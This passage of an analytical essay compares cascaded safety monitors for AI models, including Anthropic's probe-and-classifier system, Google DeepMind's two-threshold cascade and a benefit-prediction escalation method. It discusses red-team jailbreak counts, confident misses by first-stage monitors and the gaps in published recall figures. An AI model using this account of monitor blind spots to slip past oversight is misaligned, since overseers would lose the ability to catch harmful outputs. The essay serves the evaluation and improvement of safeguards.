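2. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.
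3. The system combines the log-odds from both monitors and refuses the request if the result is too high:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

It makes sense to keep the probe's score in the final decision, because log-odds from independent evidence add up, and averaging them with equal weights ranks exchanges in the same order as adding them. On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone. Combining two external classifiers of different sizes helped much less. Their scores were more closely correlated than those of the probe and the Haiku classifier, so the probe apparently contributes evidence that the classifier misses. The researchers chose the weights on the same exchanges they tested on, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

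In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, that would be 55,000 escalations and 500 flags, so the second stage cleared 99% of what the probe sent it. Refusing 5.5% of exchanges would have annoyed many users, but escalating that many to a second check is manageable.

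The researchers also tested a cascade with a small language model as its first stage. It escalated about 10% of traffic, and the first stage used 77% of the cascade's computing. A probe used as the first stage needs almost no computing.

| System | Computing cost | Flag rate | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
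| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two language models in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the 0.38% published for the original system in 2025 to 0.05%. The rebuilt version of the earlier design is a closer comparison. It flagged 0.073%, so the drop from there was about a third. Both intermediate systems flagged less than the final one. The systems guarded different Claude models, so some of these differences may come from the traffic. The reduction in computing is much larger and harder to attribute to traffic.

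The evidence on jailbreaks is encouraging but limited. A high-risk jailbreak is one that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Red-teamers found one in the final system after 30 hours of work on it, and it didn't answer all eight questions. But if the final system and the rebuilt one were equally easy to break, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 jailbreaks would be found in the final system, given the number of attempts on each. Failure to find a jailbreak in a bounty programme is also weak reassurance. Nobody in the programme found one that answered all eight questions for the cascade of two language models, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

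### Why a flag rate is not precision

The flag rate mixes correct flags with false alarms. With $\pi$ for the base rate,

$$\text{flag rate} = \pi \times \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false positive rate}$$

and precision is the first term divided by the whole. Since recall can't exceed 100%, precision can't exceed the base rate divided by the flag rate. For a flag rate of 0.05%, the limits are as follows.

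| Base rate | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 100% |

Nobody outside Anthropic knows which row applies. If one exchange in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with such weapons, at least 98% of the flags are false alarms.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues count all refused queries. Either way, the false positive rate is very low and can't be much above 0.05%, but the figure doesn't measure recall.

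### A cascade with two thresholds

In Anthropic's cascade, every exchange that the probe scores as suspicious gets a second check. In Google DeepMind's cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, the probe can also flag a request without a second check. This cascade has two thresholds, $t_0$ and $t_1$. The system passes a request if the probe's score is at or below $t_0$ and flags it if the score is at or above $t_1$. If the score is in between, a language model decides.

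The cost rule shows when this is sensible. Suppose the probe is calibrated, the second check is always right, and each check costs $k$. With $F$ for the cost of a false alarm and $M$ for the cost of a miss, an operator who relies on the probe alone loses $sM$ on average by passing an exchange with score $s$, or $(1-s)F$ by flagging it, and picks the cheaper option. The second check saves that loss, so it is worth its cost if both amounts are larger than $k$, which means

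$$\frac{k}{M} < s < 1-\frac{k}{F}$$

If the operator assigns a loss of 1,000 to a miss, 100 to a wrongful refusal and 1 to a check, it should check every exchange scoring between 0.1% and 99%. A check reduces the expected loss most at a score of 9.1%, above which refusing has a lower expected loss than answering. The scores uncertain enough to check therefore extend far beyond those near 50% and include everything in B's lower band.

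Kramár and colleagues choose the thresholds from labelled data instead. They start by sending every request to the language model. Then they work inwards from the probe's highest and lowest scores, returning requests to the probe wherever this adds the least error per language-model call avoided. Sometimes this reduces the error, because the probe correctly classifies some requests that the language model gets wrong, so a cascade can make fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone.

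The comparison used a weighted error rate in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most. The selected probe had an error rate of 2.64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify every request, had one of 2.04%. The cascade of the two had a lower error rate than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more expensive model, did worse than Flash as the second stage. The error rate also rose when the language model received more requests than it did in the best cascade.

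The saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. The error bars are wide and overlap for most systems. The researchers also picked the cascade's best point from its results on the test data, which favours the cascade. They give two figures for the share of requests that reach Flash, 8% and about 3%. The lower figure fits the reported cost better, unless the requests that reached Flash were unusually short.

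Letting the probe flag requests by itself is also risky when attacks are rare, because most of the requests with the highest scores may be harmless, as with monitor C at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. Where attacks are this rare, an operator should send those requests to the second check too, as Anthropic does.

### When the first monitor is confidently wrong

Both cascades pass low-scoring exchanges without a second check. Many other designs escalate the cases the first monitor is least certain about. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, for example, describes calibrating a small guard model's scores and deferring only uncertain inputs to a larger one. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) show in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* how such a rule can fail.

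Their monitors look for high-stakes conversations, a broader category than harmful requests. A probe on a small Llama model scores each conversation, and a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, can provide a second check. The researchers compare their method with a 2025 method from McKenzie and colleagues, which collects a batch of conversations and sends on those with scores closest to the batch's median.

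In one conversation, a user asked for the best way to damage someone's car, and the assistant explained how to force a tyre iron into the sidewall of a tyre. The probe gave this conversation a score close to zero, while Gemma correctly gave it a score close to 100%. But the probe's score was so far from the median that the conversation ranked only 100th out of 128 for uncertainty. With a budget for rechecking only a fifth of the batch, about 26 conversations, it would not have been sent to Gemma.

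The same rule also selected a report that didn't need a second check. The probe correctly gave an ordinary report on a wrist scan a score of 5%. This was the 24th closest score to the median, so the report went to Gemma, which wrongly scored it close to 100%. McKenzie and colleagues' method averages the two scores, and the average of about 53% would turn a correct verdict into a false alarm at a threshold of 50%.

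Better calibration wouldn't solve the problem of confident misses. Even a calibrated monitor like C gives very low scores to the harmful exchanges it misses, so a rule that escalates only exchanges with scores in the middle will never pick them.

### Predicting the benefit of a second opinion

Pona and colleagues propose to escalate a conversation when the second opinion is likely to improve the score. For a conversation $x$ whose correct label is $y$, they define the benefit as

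$$v = P_{\text{expert}}(y \mid x) - P_{\text{probe}}(y \mid x)$$

where each $P$ is the probability that a monitor assigns to the correct label. For the car conversation $v$ was +1.00, and for the wrist scan it was −0.95. Nobody knows the correct label of a new conversation, so the method has to predict $v$:

1. Run both monitors on labelled examples and calculate $v$ for each.
2. Train a second probe on the same activations to predict $v$.
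3. Use Learn-then-Test to choose a threshold that keeps the share of escalated conversations within a budget.
4. In use, escalate a conversation if its predicted benefit is above the threshold, and replace the first probe's score with the expert's.

The second probe predicted a benefit of −0.66 for the wrist scan, so the original verdict stood. It selected the car conversation for escalation. The method decides whether to escalate each conversation as it arrives, while McKenzie and colleagues' method has to wait for a batch.

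Pona and colleagues tested the method on online chats, clinical notes, doctor-patient conversations, and exchanges in which a model uses tools. With a budget of 35%, it beat escalation by uncertainty by 4.0 percentage points of AUROC and 2.8 points of accuracy. Most of this advantage came from choosing better cases to escalate. When both methods worked on batches and escalated the same number of conversations, the advantage was still 3.8 points of AUROC and 2.8 points of accuracy.

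Part of the advantage may come from the training data. The researchers trained the first probe on 8,000 synthetic examples and the second on 1,380 labelled examples from the same four collections as the test. The second probe could therefore learn where the first one fails on this kind of input. Retraining the first probe on those 1,380 examples would show how much of the gain depends on predicting benefit separately.

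The results for each collection support this suspicion. The table shows what each method escalated with a 20% budget, and the average benefit of Gemma's check.

| | Average benefit, all cases | Escalated by predicted benefit | Average benefit of those | Escalated by uncertainty | Average benefit of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online chats | 0.24 | 32% | 0.47 | 11% | 0.49 |
| Clinical notes | 0.10 | 8% | 0.38 | 15% | 0.12 |
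| Doctor–patient conversations | 0.14 | 32% | 0.25 | 11% | 0.33 |
| Tool use | 0.09 | 8% | 0.30 | 35% | 0.16 |

Selecting inputs by uncertainty used most of the budget on tool use, where Gemma helped least, while selecting by predicted benefit used most of it on chats, where Gemma helped most. An operator could get some of this gain without a second probe by measuring how much the expert helps with each kind of input and dividing the budget accordingly. But selecting by predicted benefit also produced better choices within clinical notes and within tool use.

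### When the second opinion is worse

A cascade can make a monitor worse if the expert is weak. Pona and colleagues tested this with a weak expert, Llama-3.2-1B, the small model whose activations the probe reads. On average its verdicts were worse than the probe's in all four collections.

If the expert is poor, a rule with a fixed quota does harm or wastes money. When the expert's score replaces the probe's and the budget is 100%, the cascade is exactly as bad as the expert alone. Averaging the two scores limits the damage, but the operator still pays for every call. The new method stopped calling the expert at about 35% of conversations even when its budget allowed 80%, because further calls hadn't improved results on the data used to choose the threshold. Even a poor expert was right about some conversations the probe got wrong, and with a budget of 35%, the new method beat uncertainty-based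 escalation by 4.4 points of AUROC and 6.6 points of accuracy.

### A guarantee for the whole cascade

The same method can guarantee accuracy instead of cost. Pona and colleagues required accuracy of at least 80%, with at most a 10% chance of falling short, and repeated the procedure on 500 random splits of the data with Gemma as the expert. They compared it with accepting any threshold that reached 80% on the calibration data.

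| | With the statistical test | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that returned a threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Trials in which accuracy fell below 80% | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Average accuracy, when there was a threshold | 82.3% | 80.3% |
| Share escalated, when there was a threshold | 45.2% | 20.8% |

With other probe designs, the failure rates were 4.2% to 6.4% with the test and 41.2% to 47.2% without it. The rates with the test are lower partly because trials in which the method returned no threshold can't count as failures. Among the trials that returned a threshold, 8.5% failed, still far below the 44% without the test. But the test more than doubles the number of calls to the expert and leaves a one-in-three chance of having no usable threshold.

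This kind of guarantee would need changes before it suited a safety monitor. About half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so reaching 80% accuracy required telling them apart from the rest. In traffic where 1% of exchanges are harmful, monitor A would meet the guarantee by passing everything, so an operator would have to set separate limits on missed harm and false alarms. Escalating 35% or 45% of traffic would also cost far more than escalating 5.5%, as Anthropic's probe does, and the gains at budgets that small matter more to a large service.

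### What companies publish about deployed monitors

To judge a deployed cascade, an outsider needs its recall and its false positive rate at the same threshold. Companies usually publish a figure close to one of these, or figures for both that come from different systems.

Claude Fable 5 has a cascade against cyberattacks that is similar to the one for weapons. According to SC Media, the first stage screens the model's activations, and a classifier then makes the final decision on whatever that stage flags. The Hacker News (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 falls back to a weaker model in under 5% of all sessions. This figure includes both justified fallbacks and false alarms, across all safeguards combined. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for the weapons cascade, because a session can contain many exchanges, each of which could trigger a fallback.

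The same article reports a result closer to a measure of recall. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single-turn harmful requests about cyberattacks, and the model complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. This is good evidence about known attacks, but it reflects the combined effect of the model's own refusals and the monitor, and it doesn't cover attacks that develop over several turns.

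Later documents compare versions in words. According to the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the new safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. When Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, it reported that the retrained classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. A reader can't tell from this whether the classifier misses 1% of harmful requests or 20%.

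Anthropic openly describes this trade-off. It says its classifiers deliberately block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, which it made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It also lists offline monitoring among its safeguards. This could find some of the harm that a cascade's first stage let through, but too late to withhold the answer.

Cunningham and colleagues come closest to reporting the two rates together. They set each monitor to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and then measured what share of red-team attacks succeeded. About 1.4% succeeded against the best probe. But this result is for one component, and it may not equal the probe's miss rate, since some of the attacks could have failed without any monitor. The final cascade's figure of 0.005 high-risk jailbreaks per thousand attempts measures how often attackers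 found a method that worked, which differs from a miss rate because an attacker who has found one can use it repeatedly.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work. It recommends that companies report performance on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, along with false positive rates on benign prompts. This would make monitors comparable, although a public benchmark can't include attacks that people invent later.

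Companies have a good reason for not publishing recall on real traffic. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful and a monitor catches 90% of those, only about one in a million of the exchanges it passes is harmful, and reviewers would have to read millions to estimate the miss rate. Precision is much easier to measure. Anthropic's cascade flags about 500 exchanges in a million, and people could read all 500. If 50 were harmful, precision would be 10% and the false positive rate 0.045%. A company could publish both figures, along with its monitor's recall on a fixed set of attacks at the same threshold, without helping attackers.
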